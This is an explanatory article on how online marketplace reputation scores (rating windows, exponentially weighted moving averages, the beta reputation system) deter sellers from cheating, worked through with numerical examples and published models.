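In the running example (v = 1, g = 0.7, δ = 0.95), the sum in brackets is 19 × (1 − 0.95^T), and the seller has reason to stay honest only if that sum divided by T is at least 0.35. For T = 50 the result is 17.538/50, or 0.3508, so the seller does slightly better by staying honest. For T = 51 it is 17.611/51, or 0.3453, so the seller does better by cheating. Doubling these results gives the seller's total loss from cheating once, compared with a gain of 0.70.

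| Window (T) | How far cheating lowers the score | Total cost of cheating, in today's money |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.90 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 1.52 |
| 25 | 0.08 | 1.10 |
| 50 | 0.040 | 0.702 |
| 51 | 0.039 | 0.691 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| 200 | 0.01 | 0.19 |

With a window of up to 50 ratings, the seller always has an incentive to be honest, however long they have been trading. If the window is 51, the seller is honest for the first 46 sales, because each rating counts for more while the window is still filling, and then cheats.

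The figure of 50 depends on two assumptions about prices. One is that the price can keep falling below zero, a harsher punishment than any real seller would accept. Suppose instead that the seller can leave once the price reaches zero, and that shoddy goods cost nothing to supply. With a window of 50, cheating on every sale until the price reaches zero is worth about 9.0, compared with 6 for staying honest forever. Staying honest is the better of these two plans only for windows of up to 27.

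The longest window that keeps the seller honest also depends on the assumed scale. If the price were proportional to the percentage of positive ratings, a lapse would cost half as much, and the longest such window would be 13.

A window measured in time has an advantage here because two effects of trading more often nearly cancel. Each rating weighs less, but the seller makes more sales before it expires. For a busy seller with a one-year window, the left-hand side of the condition is close to (1 − e^(−r))/r, where r is the seller's annual discount rate. This stays above 0.35 unless r exceeds about 2.66. If the only reason to discount the future is the risk of going out of business, a rate that high means the seller has less than a 7% chance of surviving the year. So a one-year window can discipline a seller with 84,165 ratings as well as one with a few hundred, provided that prices respond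 to tiny changes in the score, which rounding makes doubtful.

### Short and harsh or long and mild

With a linear price rule, the shortest window always gives the strongest incentive, because a longer window spreads the same total punishment over more sales and the seller discounts the later losses. Marketplaces nevertheless use long windows, and Aperjis and Johari (2010), in *Optimal Windows for Aggregating Ratings in Electronic Marketplaces*, explain when this makes sense. Whether a mild, lasting punishment deters better than an intense, brief one depends on how sharply buyers react to a small drop in the seller's score.

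In the model, a seller's goods vary in quality, and the seller is tempted to describe a poor item as a good one. The condition for honesty has the form q × F(T, δ) ≥ 1, where q reflects the average quality of the goods and F measures the punishment.

1. Each item is good with probability q. Otherwise it is worthless, and an honest description of it earns nothing.
2. A seller with a perfect record who lies about a worthless item receives the full price of a good one.
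3. The lie earns a bad rating, which lowers the price of good items by some fraction for the next T sales. This fraction is the intensity of the punishment.
4. The seller has a good item to sell only in a share q of those sales, so the expected loss is q × intensity × (δ + δ² + … + δ^T), measured in full prices. F is the intensity multiplied by the sum in brackets, and honesty pays if q × F is at least 1.

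In this version, a window of one rating can never deter lying, because a seller who lies gains a whole sale today and loses at most one sale tomorrow. A linear price fails at every window length, because one bad rating in T lowers the price by 1/T and the total punishment is still less than one sale.

Suppose buyers react more sharply, so the price is the share of positive ratings raised to the fifth power. One bad rating in ten then cuts the price by 41%. With δ = 0.95, the punishment is greatest at a window of 9 ratings, where F is about 3.1. With δ = 0.99, it is greatest at 20 ratings, because a more patient seller cares more about the later part of a long punishment.

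Quality affects the best window less directly, since q multiplies F without changing which window makes F largest. Sellers whose goods are mostly good have more to lose from a bad score, so the marketplace can keep even fairly impatient ones honest, and short windows work best on impatient sellers. If nine items in ten are good, a window of three deters cheating by sellers with discount factors down to about 0.63, and no other length does better. If only four in ten are good, the best window is six, and it deters only sellers with discount factors of about 0.90 or more, so a marketplace with both kinds of seller has to compromise on window length.

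This calculation covers only a seller with a perfect record. A price curve that is steep near the top is nearly flat lower down, so a seller with several bad ratings has much less reason to avoid another.

### Missing and mistaken ratings

If buyers often leave no rating, it matters whether the window counts ratings or days. Suppose half of all buyers, chosen at random, rate a seller whose score covers the last T ratings. Each sale is half as likely to affect the score, but each rating stays in the window for twice as many sales. The expected punishment for cheating is the same size but arrives later, so in the running example the longest window that keeps the seller honest falls from 50 ratings to 24. If only one buyer in three leaves a rating, it falls to 16. A one-year window largely avoids this problem because each rating expires after a year, however few ratings there are, and counts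 for more when there are fewer of them.

The buyers who stay silent are unlikely to be a random sample. Web Retailer estimates from eBay's community forums that 20 to 30% of satisfied buyers leave feedback, compared with about 90% of unhappy ones. If that is roughly right and a quarter of satisfied buyers leave feedback, the seller with 96.6% disappointed only about 1% of buyers. Forum posts are weak evidence, though, and sellers who have just received a bad rating probably write more of them.

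To get more ratings, Amazon has let customers rate a seller with stars alone since August 2025. Amazon told sellers in *Update to seller feedback experience* (2025) that many of the star-only ratings in its tests came from satisfied customers who had not previously left written feedback.

Mistaken ratings weaken the incentive whatever the length of the window. If one rating in ten is wrong, the longest workable window in the running example shrinks from 50 ratings to 36. Mistakes also make an honest seller's score vary, especially if the window is short. At that error rate, the score averages 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for a window of 36 ratings and 0.6 for a window of one. Under the fixed price rule, this variation does not affect the seller's average income, but it would matter to a small business that could not survive a bad month.

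Marketplaces can correct some mistakes. eBay announced in 2025 that it would remove negative and neutral feedback about late delivery if the seller had shipped on time with eBay's labels and tracking and the parcel arrived after eBay had refunded the buyer.

### Buyers who expect the seller to cheat

In all these calculations, a fixed rule sets the price from the score. *Efficiency and Robustness of Binary Feedback Mechanisms in Trading Environments* (Dellarocas, 2003) instead assumes that buyers predict how a seller with a given record will behave and bid accordingly. Honesty at every sale is then impossible, and the length of the window matters much less.

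In this model a seller offers one item per period by auction, and the winner pays the second-highest bid. A good item is worth v to the second-highest bidder, and a bad one is worth nothing. After payment the seller either makes an honest effort, which costs g, or cheats. Even an honest seller delivers a bad item with probability α, perhaps because it breaks in the post. A cheating seller delivers a bad item with a higher probability, β. Buyers see only the item, so they cannot tell bad luck from cheating. They rate the item truthfully, and later buyers see how many of N recent ratings are negative. Each new rating replaces one of the N at random. If it always replaced the oldest, the seller would know which rating was about to expire and could exploit that.

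A bad rating can lower the price only if sellers with bad ratings are less honest. If the seller were always honest, buyers would know that every bad rating was an accident and would bid as much after one as before. The seller could then cheat without lowering later bids, and so would cheat.

In the best equilibrium, a seller with no negatives is always honest. A seller with x negatives is honest with probability

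1 − x × (1 − δ + δ/N) × g / (v × δ × (β − α)²)

and buyers lower their bids to match. For this equilibrium to exist, the item must be worth enough compared with the cost of honesty:

v/g > (δ + N(1 − δ)) / (δ × (β − α)²)

If v/g is less than β/(β − α)², the seller always cheats, whatever the window. A high v/g does not guarantee the good outcome, because there is always another equilibrium in which buyers expect cheating and the seller cheats.

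### What accidents cost

The loss of efficiency follows from three steps.

1. Cheating saves g and raises the chance of a bad rating by β − α.
2. To deter cheating, a bad rating must therefore cost the seller at least g/(β − α) in today's money.
3. An honest seller gets a bad rating with probability α, and so loses αg/(β − α) per sale on average through bad luck.

Starting with a clean record, the seller therefore earns the equivalent of

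(1 − α)v − g − αg/(β − α)

per sale. A seller who could make a binding promise to be honest would earn the same amount without the last term. N appears nowhere in the formula. A longer window makes each bad rating last longer but lowers the price by less, and the seller's total loss has to be the same. Dellarocas also proves that no equilibrium does better even if buyers can see every rating the seller has ever received. The single latest rating is as good as the whole history.

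Suppose, using the running figures, that 5% of honest sales and all dishonest ones go wrong. A seller who could make a binding promise would earn 0.25 per sale. The loss from accidents is 0.05 × 0.7/0.95, or about 0.037, which leaves 0.213, 85% of what the binding promise would earn.

If buyers see only the latest rating, they bid 0.95 when it is good and 0.17 when it is bad. When it is bad, the seller is honest only 18% of the time. Over a long career, the latest rating is bad 22% of the time, and the seller cheats on 18% of all sales. If buyers see five ratings, the price falls more gently, by about 0.19 for each bad one, but the seller's earnings from a clean start are still 0.213. The result requires a condition on v/g that fails when buyers see six or more ratings. With more frequent trade and a discount factor of 0.99, the condition would hold for up to 28 ratings.

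Mistaken ratings have the same effect as extra accidents. If buyers in this example get one rating in twenty wrong, an honest seller receives a bad rating 9.5% of the time instead of 5%, and a cheating seller 95% of the time instead of always. The loss rises to about 0.078 per sale and efficiency falls from 85% to 69%, but a window of one rating still does as well as the full history.

The loss is much smaller if accidents are as rare as Dellarocas thinks they are on eBay. If 1% of honest sales go wrong and 1% of dishonest ones turn out well, efficiency is above 95% once v is 1.22 times g, and above 99% once v is 2.04 times g. The model then predicts that 0.98% of ratings will be negative. This fits the earlier eBay sample, in which 99.1% were positive, and Dellarocas takes the low share of negative ratings as a sign that the system was working well. The match is weaker evidence than it looks,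 because most of the predicted 0.98% comes from the assumption that 1% of honest sales go wrong. Unhappy buyers who were afraid to complain would have produced a similar figure, and Dellarocas does not rule this out.

### When silence counts as praise

Dellarocas compares three ways to treat a missing rating: counting it as positive, counting it as negative, or ignoring the sale. Counting it as positive is never worse than the other two. This lowers the rate of bad ratings by the same proportion for honest and cheating sellers, so the ratio α/(β − α), which determines the loss from accidents, stays the same. Ignoring the sale does equally well only if satisfied and unhappy buyers are equally likely to leave a rating.

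Dellarocas recommended this policy to eBay in 2003. eBay's recent automatic ratings come close to it, and eBay counts them towards the percentage as well as the total.

However, because fewer lapses lead to a bad rating under this policy, each bad rating has to cost the seller more, which is possible only for items with a high enough value. If one unhappy buyer in three leaves a rating, the minimum v/g triples. The running example, where v/g is about 1.43, would then fall far short. It would also fail under the fixed price rule, where the discounted sum would have to reach 1.05 but even a window of one rating gives only 0.95. eBay's version is less lenient because it sets conditions on delivery and complaints.

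In the field experiment by Nosko and Tadelis described earlier, however, buyers did better when silence counted against the seller. That experiment dealt with a different problem, steering buyers towards better sellers, and silence was a clue to which sellers were worse. In Dellarocas's model, all sellers have the same abilities and costs, so silence cannot help buyers choose between them, and the only problem is how to discourage cheating.

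### Which kind of buyer

Under the fixed rule, a seller can be honest at every sale even when accidents happen, provided the window is short enough, because buyers pay less for a lower score whether or not the seller has become less honest. This is impossible under Dellarocas's assumptions, where buyers pay less for a lower score only because sellers with that score cheat more often.

The fixed rule better describes buyers who glance at a percentage without asking what produced it. It also fits a marketplace that uses a formula to rank sellers or award badges. A formula can keep penalizing accidents even when everyone knows the seller is honest, which well-informed buyers would not do. A marketplace may therefore be able to get sellers to behave more honestly than buyers could by themselves.

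Dellarocas's approach suits experienced buyers, or any market that has run long enough under the same rules. If sellers with two negative ratings let down two buyers in five, and word gets around, bids for their goods will gradually fall to match, without buyers having to solve equations. The fixed rule may therefore describe the first months after a marketplace changes its scoring, and the equilibrium may describe what happens later.

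The equilibrium has a weakness because sellers have no incentive to be honest at the exact rate it requires. In the example with one rating, the bids are right only if a seller with a bad rating is honest 18% of the time, but that seller earns the same from honesty as from cheating.

### When some sellers are always honest

In Dellarocas's model, buyers know what kind of seller they face. In later work on limited records, the seller may also be a committed type who never cheats.

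In *Limited Records and Reputation Bubbles* (2014), Liu and Skrzypacz study buyers who see only a fixed number of the seller's most recent actions, without noise. An opportunistic seller cheats when the record is clean, behaves well until the lapse has dropped out of view, and then cheats again. While the lapse is visible, buyers know that the seller is an opportunist, but they trust the seller more as the lapse gets older because they expect the seller to want a clean record before cheating again. Liu and Skrzypacz call this a reputation bubble.

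Ekmekci (2011), in *Sustainable Reputations with Rating Systems*, studies whether a marketplace gains by hiding information when outcomes are noisy. It gains nothing if buyers are certain that the seller is an ordinary opportunist, which agrees with Dellarocas's result that the full history and the latest rating do equally well. But if buyers think the seller might be committed to honesty, a suitable rating system with a finite number of grades has an equilibrium in which a patient seller always expects to earn almost as much as one who could make a binding promise. The theorem of Cripps and colleagues rules this out when buyers can see the full history. By publishing only a coarse grade, a marketplace can stop buyers from ever learning for certain that a seller is ordinary, so the seller always has a reputation worth protecting. Ekmekci's system has to be designed for this purpose, and a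 plain average of the last T ratings may not have the same effect.

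## The exponentially weighted moving average

Under a window, a rating counts in full until the day it expires. An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) lets it fade a little with every sale. The marketplace keeps a fixed share of the seller's old score and makes up the rest from the new rating:

new score = λ × old score + (1 − λ) × new rating

The retention factor, λ, lies between 0 and 1. Fan and colleagues proposed this rule for online markets after finding that neither totals nor lifetime averages keep sellers honest indefinitely, but the rule is much older. According to *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts*, a set of university course notes, Roberts introduced it in 1959 for quality control, where it helps inspectors notice that a process has drifted. The notes use λ for the weight on the new observation, so a λ of 0.25 there corresponds to 0.75 here.

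### How a lapse fades

The old score contains the rating before last, the score before that contains an earlier one, and so on. Substituting the rule into itself again and again gives

score = (1 − λ) × (latest rating + λ × the one before + λ² × the one before that + …)

Each rating enters the score with a weight of 1 − λ, and that weight is multiplied by λ at every later sale. In the notation of the condition for honesty, w_k = (1 − λ) × λ^(k−1). After n ratings, the seller's starting score still has a weight of λⁿ.

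If λ = 0.9 and a seller with a perfect score of 1 cheats once, the score falls to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. One honest sale raises it to 0.82 and a second to 0.838. After seven honest sales the score is 0.904, so the seller has recovered about half the loss, and after 22 it is 0.98. The score never quite returns to 1, but the difference soon becomes too small to matter.

The lifetime average follows the same rule with a retention factor of (t − 1)/t, which is 0.9 at the tenth sale and 0.99 at the hundredth. An EWMA keeps the retention factor constant. It also stores only one number per seller instead of the whole list of ratings.

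### An incentive that does not wear out

Fan and colleagues work out what a point of score is worth to the seller.

1. An extra point raises the next price by v.
2. A share λ of the point survives to the sale after that, when it is worth δ × λ × v from the seller's point of view, and so on.
3. Adding these up gives v/(1 − δλ) for the whole point.
4. Each unit of rating adds 1 − λ points, which buyers see one period later.

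The condition for honesty is therefore

δ × v × (1 − λ)/(1 − δλ) ≥ g/2

Under an exponentially weighted moving average, the penalty for cheating depends on neither the length of a seller's record nor the current score. A seller with ten thousand ratings faces the same penalty as a seller with ten, and so does one whose score has already fallen to 0.3. This avoids the inertia of the lifetime average, in which each new rating counts for less as the record grows.

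Rearranged for λ, the condition becomes Fan and colleagues' Proposition 5. It is always in the seller's interest to be honest if

λ < (2δv − g)/(2δv − δg)

In the running example, the right-hand side is 1.2/1.235, or about 0.972. The last two columns of this table are about mistaken ratings, which come up below.

| λ | How far cheating lowers the next score | Total cost of cheating, in today's money | As steady as an average of | Standard deviation with 5% mistaken negatives |
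|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.90 | 1 rating | 0.44 |
| 0.632 | 0.74 | 1.75 | 4.4 ratings | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 1.31 | 19 ratings | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.97 | 39 ratings | 0.07 |
| 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 66 ratings | 0.05 |
| 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.55 | 99 ratings | 0.04 |

The seller gains 0.70 by cheating, so the seller is honest at 0.97 and cheats from the first sale at 0.98. Under a lifetime average, by contrast, the seller is honest at first and cheats later.

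The limit on λ rises with the seller's patience, from about 0.865 for a discount factor of 0.8 to about 0.995 for one of 0.99. When λ and δ are both close to 1, 1 − λ has to be at least about 0.54 times 1 − δ in the running example. Old ratings must therefore lose weight at least a little more than half as fast as the seller discounts the future. Busy sellers discount less between one sale and the next, so a λ that deters an occasional seller from cheating also deters a busy one. If δ is below 0.35, no λ works, because even a score based only on the latest rating would cost the cheat less than 0.70.

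Missing ratings lower the limit on λ. If only a share q of buyers, chosen at random, leave ratings, the incentive is the same as if every buyer left one and each new rating had a weight of q × (1 − λ). In the running example, the highest workable λ falls from 0.972 to 0.943 if half the buyers leave ratings, and to 0.915 if a third do.

All of this depends on the fixed price rule. If buyers instead bid what they expect to receive, as in Dellarocas's model, neither an EWMA nor a window can sustain honesty at every sale.

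### When the seller knows the end is coming

A seller who plans to abandon an account has fewer future prices to lose. Suppose the seller knows the date and the buyers do not. With K sales still to come after the present one, the condition becomes

δ × v × (1 − λ) × (1 − δ^K × λ^K)/(1 − δλ) ≥ g/2

On the last sale, K is zero and the seller cheats, as under any scoring rule. On the second-to-last sale, cheating can affect only one later price, and honesty pays if δ × v × (1 − λ) is at least g/2. In the running example, this requires λ to be below about 0.632, so that a lapse lowers the next price enough to outweigh the gain from cheating.

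By Proposition 6, the seller cheats only at the end if λ is below 1 − g/(2δv). If λ is higher, the seller stays honest until the number of sales still to come falls below a threshold, K*. At λ = 0.9, cheating costs the seller 0.71 when five sales are still to come after the current one and 0.61 when four are. The seller is therefore honest while at least five are still to come, and cheats on the last five sales. At λ = 0.95, the seller cheats on the last 13.

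Fan and colleagues' numerical results for a game of 100 periods follow the same pattern: a larger λ brings more cheating, and brings it sooner. If the goods never change, a smaller λ is always at least as good at preventing it. (This stops being true when some items are worth much more than others.)

They take the leaving date as given rather than letting the seller choose it. As with the other averages, a seller could cheat until the price falls to zero and then leave. If shoddy goods again cost nothing to supply, this plan is worth about 3.2 at λ = 0.9, compared with 6 for staying honest forever. It becomes better than honesty once λ exceeds about 0.957. Proposition 5, which allows negative prices, gives a higher threshold of 0.972.

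### The starting score

An EWMA needs a starting value. In quality control, according to the course notes, this is the target value if there is one and otherwise the mean of some preliminary data. A marketplace has neither for a new seller, so it has to choose a starting value some other way, and if λ is high, that choice affects the seller's score for a long time.

Suppose newcomers start at zero and λ is 0.9. An honest newcomer needs 22 sales to reach a score of 0.9. If honest delivery costs 0.7, the first 12 sales lose money, and with discounting these early losses outweigh the later profits. The whole career is worth about −0.9, so a newcomer who understood this would stay out of the market. Honesty from a start of zero is profitable only if λ is below about 0.877. Starting newcomers at 0.5 raises that limit to about 0.965, but it also lets sellers replace a discarded identity with one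 that already has value.

Both limits are stricter than the limit of 0.972 in Proposition 5. That proposition compares honesty with cheating for a seller who is going to trade anyway, and does not cover whether trading is worthwhile.

A seller who starts dealing honestly can raise a bad score faster than under a lifetime average. When λ is 0.9, a seller with the lowest possible score, −1, reaches 0.9 after 29 honest sales.

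### The price of forgetting

A score that reacts quickly to cheating also reacts quickly to mistakes. When errors are independent, the variance of a weighted average is the variance of a single rating times the sum of the squared weights. For a long-running EWMA that sum is

(1 − λ)² × (1 + λ² + λ⁴ + …) = (1 − λ)/(1 + λ)

The course notes give the same result as λ/(2 − λ) because their λ is the weight on the new observation, while λ here is the weight on the previous average. An ordinary average of N ratings has 1/N of the variance of a single rating, so an EWMA has the same variance as an ordinary average of (1 + λ)/(1 − λ) ratings. That is about 70 ratings at λ = 0.972 and about 4.4 at λ = 0.632.

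Suppose 5% of honest sales receive a negative rating by mistake. An honest seller's score then averages 0.9, with a standard deviation of about 0.05 at λ = 0.972 and 0.21 at λ = 0.632. A seller who cheats on one sale in ten averages 0.71. The difference between the two averages is more than three times the honest seller's standard deviation at λ = 0.972, so a buyer has some chance of telling the sellers apart, but it is less than one standard deviation at λ = 0.632. Lowering λ to protect buyers against a seller's last few sales therefore makes it much harder for them to choose between sellers.

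Mistakes also come in clusters, which the formula does not account for. A courier's bad week might produce three undeserved negative ratings in a row, which would lower a perfect score to 0.46 at λ = 0.9 but only to 0.84 at λ = 0.972.

In the running example, the longest window that kept the seller honest was 50 ratings, and with the same mistakes its standard deviation is about 0.06. The slowest workable EWMA deters cheating equally well and is a little steadier, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A window of 70 ratings would be as steady, but cheating would then cost the seller only 0.53. The EWMA does better because it puts more weight on a rating at first (0.028 against 0.02 for the window), when the seller cares most about the price, and spreads the rest over a long tail. The tail does little to deter a seller who discounts the future, but it helps to average out errors.

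The advantage is modest, and the mistakes reduce it. Because an honest seller sometimes gets a bad rating anyway, honesty earns slightly less than it would without mistakes, and the limits fall to 0.969 for the EWMA and 46 ratings for the window. An EWMA also has the practical advantage that ratings never expire, so a seller can't wait for one to drop out.

### The beta reputation system

The EWMA shown so far treats a newcomer's single good rating and a veteran's thousandth in the same way, and the published number does not tell buyers how much evidence lies behind it. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, start from that evidence. They count the good feedback, r, and the bad feedback, s, and use them to estimate the chance that the next transaction will go well. The name comes from the beta distribution, the standard way to describe uncertainty about an unknown probability.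 If every probability is equally likely before any feedback arrives, the estimate is

(r + 1)/(r + s + 2)

Seven good transactions and one bad one give 8/10, or 0.8. Stretched to run from −1 to 1, the score is

(r − s)/(r + s + 2)

which is 0.6 in this case. One good rating gives only a third, and ten give 0.83. The 2 in the denominator acts like one good and one bad rating that every seller starts with, so a short record stays close to zero.

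As it stands, this is a lifetime average with a cautious start, and it has the lifetime average's weakness. The seller in the running example would begin to cheat at sale 38, two sales earlier than before. Jøsang and Ismail therefore add a forgetting factor, λ. The marketplace multiplies both r and s by λ before adding new feedback. When λ is 1, all past feedback keeps its full weight. Lower values discount old feedback more heavily, and at 0 only the latest rating counts.

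One example is a seller who gets 25 good ratings followed by 25 bad ones. With no forgetting, it takes all 25 bad ratings to bring the score back to zero. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, the seventh bad rating takes the score below zero.

Forgetting limits how high a score can go in this system. Because old evidence keeps shrinking, r + s can never exceed 1/(1 − λ), while the 2 in the denominator stays fixed. The score of a seller with only good ratings therefore levels off at 1/(3 − 2λ), which is 0.83 when λ is 0.9, 0.63 when it is 0.7 and a third when it is 0.

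On a long record, the beta score is the EWMA multiplied by this ceiling. If buyers pay the score times v, honesty in the running example beats cheating only when λ is between about 0.16 and 0.969. Below about 0.79, even the highest price an honest seller can get is less than the 0.70 cost of delivering honestly. A marketplace could avoid the problem by multiplying the published score by 3 − 2λ, which makes it equal to the EWMA once the record is long.

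ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone (2009), in *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*, examine how forgetting affects the estimate. Their first example has five good transactions followed by a bad one. Without forgetting, the bad transaction lowers the estimated chance that the next one will be good from 0.86 to 0.75. With a forgetting factor of 0.5, the estimate falls from 0.75 to just under a half.

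They also prove that forgetting limits certainty. With a factor of 0.9, the system's certainty can never exceed that of a system without forgetting after ten observations. (They write eight, but their formula gives ten.) In the noise calculation above, the same λ was equivalent to 19 ratings. If a seller's habits are fixed, 19 is the right figure, and the beta system understates certainty because it treats every old rating as weaker evidence.

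Whether forgetting improves predictions depends on how often behavior changes. ElSalamouny and colleagues test this on a partner who moves at random between four states, in which transactions succeed with probability 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0. If the partner usually stays in the same state between transactions, some forgetting helps, though the best amount is hard to find. If the partner usually changes state, the long-run average predicts better than recent behavior. If the partner never changes state, any forgetting discards useful evidence.

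That advice fits partners whose behavior doesn't depend on the score, but Fan and colleagues' seller responds to it. If such a seller behaved impeccably for years, a marketplace might conclude that it no longer needed to discount old ratings. Setting λ to 1 would then remove the seller's reason for behaving well.

### If the price is not a straight line

The fixed bounds of an EWMA make a linear price possible, but nothing forces buyers to follow one.

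How the price rose with the reputation score made a large difference in the simulations in *Macau* (Hazard and Singh, 2013). The program searched through possible sequences of cooperative and selfish moves for the one that paid a seller best. Under a beta score without forgetting, sellers never cooperated when the price rose in proportion to the score or more slowly, and instead used up the reputation they had. When the price rose more than proportionately, the score worked quite well.

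The poor results with a linear price in these simulations may be due as much to the score's long memory as to the price. The sellers were impatient, with discount factors of 0.8 or less in most runs, and they began with records of ten ratings. In the running example, a seller that impatient would cheat from the ninth sale under a lifetime average, but an EWMA with λ below 0.865 would keep it honest with a linear price.

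Under an EWMA, however, the shape of the price function matters. Suppose the price is v times the square root of the score, which flattens towards the top. At λ = 0.9, one lapse from a perfect score then costs the seller 0.68 instead of 1.31, so cheating pays. To keep the seller honest, λ has to fall to about 0.89, where the score is only as steady as an average of 17 ratings. A marketplace that relied on Proposition 5 and chose 0.97 would set λ far too high to deter cheating.

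A price that rises more steeply at higher scores has the opposite effect. If the price is v times the square of the score and λ is 0.97, a lapse from a perfect score costs 1.42, almost twice as much as with a linear price. But at low scores the price barely changes with the score. Below a score of about 0.31, a lapse costs less than 0.70 even for a seller who intends to be honest from then on, so the sellers with the worst records have the least reason to improve.

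The seller's incentive is therefore independent of the current score only if price is a linear function of the score. Under any price rule, however, the next EWMA score depends only on the current score and the new rating. As long as buyers look only at the score, two sellers with the same score therefore face the same incentive, regardless of how many sales each has made.

Rewards that come in steps can strengthen or weaken the incentive to be honest. In this example, a score of 0.9 or more earns a badge and the score has no other effect. At λ = 0.9, a seller with a perfect score who cheats once drops to 0.8 and loses the badge for seven sales. If the badge adds an eighth of v to the price, cheating once and then selling honestly is not profitable. But the seller could also give up the badge and cheat on every sale, and the badge has to add about 0.74 of v to prevent that. At λ = 0.97, cheating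 once lowers a perfect score only to 0.94, so the seller keeps the badge and profits from cheating.

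## Choosing how fast to forget

So far every sale in the running example has been worth the same. Real sellers may offer both phone cases and laptops, so they can earn a good score on the phone cases and then cheat on a laptop. In the mid-2000s some eBay sellers listed almost worthless items just to collect ratings.

The gain from cheating depends on today's item, but the loss depends on what the seller sells later. Suppose cheating always saves 70% of an item's value and later items are worth 1 each. At λ = 0.9, cheating once costs the seller 1.31, so cheating is profitable on any item worth more than about 1.9. Even at λ = 0, it is profitable on any item worth more than 2.7.

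### A best rate in the middle

Fan and colleagues simulated a seller making 100 sales. They drew each item's value uniformly at random between zero and a maximum, and also drew at random the share of that value the seller would save by cheating. Raising the maximum made no difference because it raised gains and losses alike. The seller cheated least often when λ was between 0.59 and 0.65, whereas with constant values a smaller λ had always been at least as good.

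A very small λ does badly here because the whole punishment falls on the next sale, which may be a cheap one. Suppose today's item is worth 1, the next is worth 0.2 and all later ones are worth 1. A seller who cheats today gains 0.70 but later loses 0.38 at λ = 0, 1.16 at λ = 0.6 and 0.68 at λ = 0.97, so of these values only λ = 0.6 deters cheating.

This reasoning assumes that the seller has some idea of what items are coming. A seller who expects the next item to be average gains nothing from the timing. There may still be a reason to avoid a very small λ, because when λ is below 0.5, one lapse takes a perfect score below zero. If prices can't go negative, the part of the drop below zero doesn't reduce what the seller earns on the next sale.

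Fan and colleagues then used a lognormal distribution, in which most items are fairly cheap and a few are very expensive. They kept the average value at 1 and varied the spread. The best λ was now around 0.5 and rose somewhat with the spread. Cheating also rose quickly with the spread, even at the best λ, so a single retention factor protects poorly against cheating when values vary a lot.

A marketplace that knew every value and cost in advance could work backwards from the last sale and set a separate λ for each sale, high when the temptation to cheat was small and low when it was large. In the simulation, this stopped all cheating except on the last sale.

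The running example shows why this works so well. If λ is just under 0.972 at ordinary sales, an extra point of score lasts a long time and is worth about 13 to the seller. Setting λ to zero for one expensive sale puts two whole points at stake, so cheating on that sale costs the seller almost 25 instead of 1.90. But no marketplace has this much information. A low λ at an expensive sale would also let one honest delivery wipe out a bad record.

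### Quick to fall, slow to rise

Fan and colleagues therefore tried a simpler rule with two retention factors, a high one after an honest sale and a low one after a dishonest one, so that the score rises slowly and falls quickly. They tested it over 20 sales whose values were lognormal, with a standard deviation 0.8 times the mean. The best combination was about 0.85 after honest sales and between 0.3 and 0.45 after dishonest ones. With these factors, the seller cheated fewer than 1.2 times on average. Since a seller always gains by cheating on the last sale, only about 0.2 of these instances per seller were avoidable.

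With factors of 0.85 and 0.4, the rule is:

- after an honest sale, new score = 0.85 × old score + 0.15
- after a dishonest sale, new score = 0.4 × old score − 0.6

If a seller with a perfect score cheats, the score drops to −0.2. A single λ of 0.4 would cause the same drop, but the score would then recover within a few sales. Here it recovers at the slow rate, so it stays low for much longer. In the running example, the total cost to the seller is 5.9, compared with 1.8 under a single λ of 0.4 and 1.5 under a single λ of 0.85.

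The drawback is that the incentive now depends on the score, which it did not under a single λ. A seller at zero who cheats loses 3.7 instead of 5.9, and one at −1 loses only 1.5.

*Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a platform for training software agents that both compete and cooperate, uses a similar rule for a different reason. It makes trust fall three times as fast as it rises, on the grounds that people behave this way, for instance in marriages and after a product fails. Trust takes about 60 steps to approach its maximum under steady cooperation and about 15 to collapse under steady defection.

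### One very expensive item

A seller might still wait for one unusually valuable item and cheat on that. Fan and colleagues call this value sniping. In their test, 19 of the 20 items were worth 1 and the other was worth more. Cheating saved the seller between 0 and 70% of an item's value, and the retention factors were 0.8 and 0.3. The rule prevented sniping when the valuable item was only moderately expensive, but the probability of cheating rose rapidly with that item's value.

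Sellers were most likely to cheat when the expensive item came sixteenth, because few sales remained. But they were more likely to cheat when it came fourth than when it came tenth. Fan and colleagues explain that sellers who cheat early still have time to rebuild their reputations.

That explanation is doubtful, because a seller with more sales ahead would also make more of them at a reduced price. A more likely reason is that a new seller has less reputation to lose. If scores start at zero, an honest seller reaches the fourth sale with a score of 0.49 and the tenth with 0.87. With a discount factor of 0.95, cheating costs about 4.5 at the fourth sale, 4.9 at the tenth and 3.6 at the sixteenth, the same order as in the simulation. No seller would cheat on the expensive item at those sales unless it were worth at least 6.4, 7.1 and 5.2, respectively.

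### Making the penalty fit the sale

The obvious remedy is to make the penalty grow with the value of the sale. Fan and colleagues subtract an extra amount from a cheating seller's score, in proportion to how far the item's value exceeds the usual 1. This reduced sniping substantially when the expensive item came fourth. They say its effect on ordinary transactions needs more study.

The extra penalty would have to be about 0.18 points per unit of extra value to match the temptation in their test. For an item worth 10, that is 1.6 points, which would lower a seller's perfect score to −2, below the bottom of the scale.

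Another option is to count an expensive sale as several ratings. At λ = 0.9, if a sale worth 5 counts as five ratings, cheating on it costs 5.4 instead of 1.3, which is more than the gain of 3.5. But an honest sale of the same size then repairs a bad score five times as fast.

Judging by simulations, either method is better than ignoring value. In *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper* (Kerr and Cohen, 2009), some simulated sellers delivered cheap items honestly and cheated on expensive ones, while keeping their share of honest sales above a minimum. Under the beta reputation system, which counted all sales equally, these sellers earned 126% of an honest seller's profit. Under three other systems they earned between 146% and 225%.

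The exception was Basic Trunits, a system Kerr and Cohen designed themselves, where the same strategy earned only 35% of an honest seller's profit. Sellers hold units of trust and must set aside enough to cover each sale. They get the units back with a bonus if they are honest and lose them if they cheat. Kerr and Cohen attribute the result to making each update proportional to the value of the sale. Unlike ordinary scores, the system also stops sellers from making a sale too large for their record.

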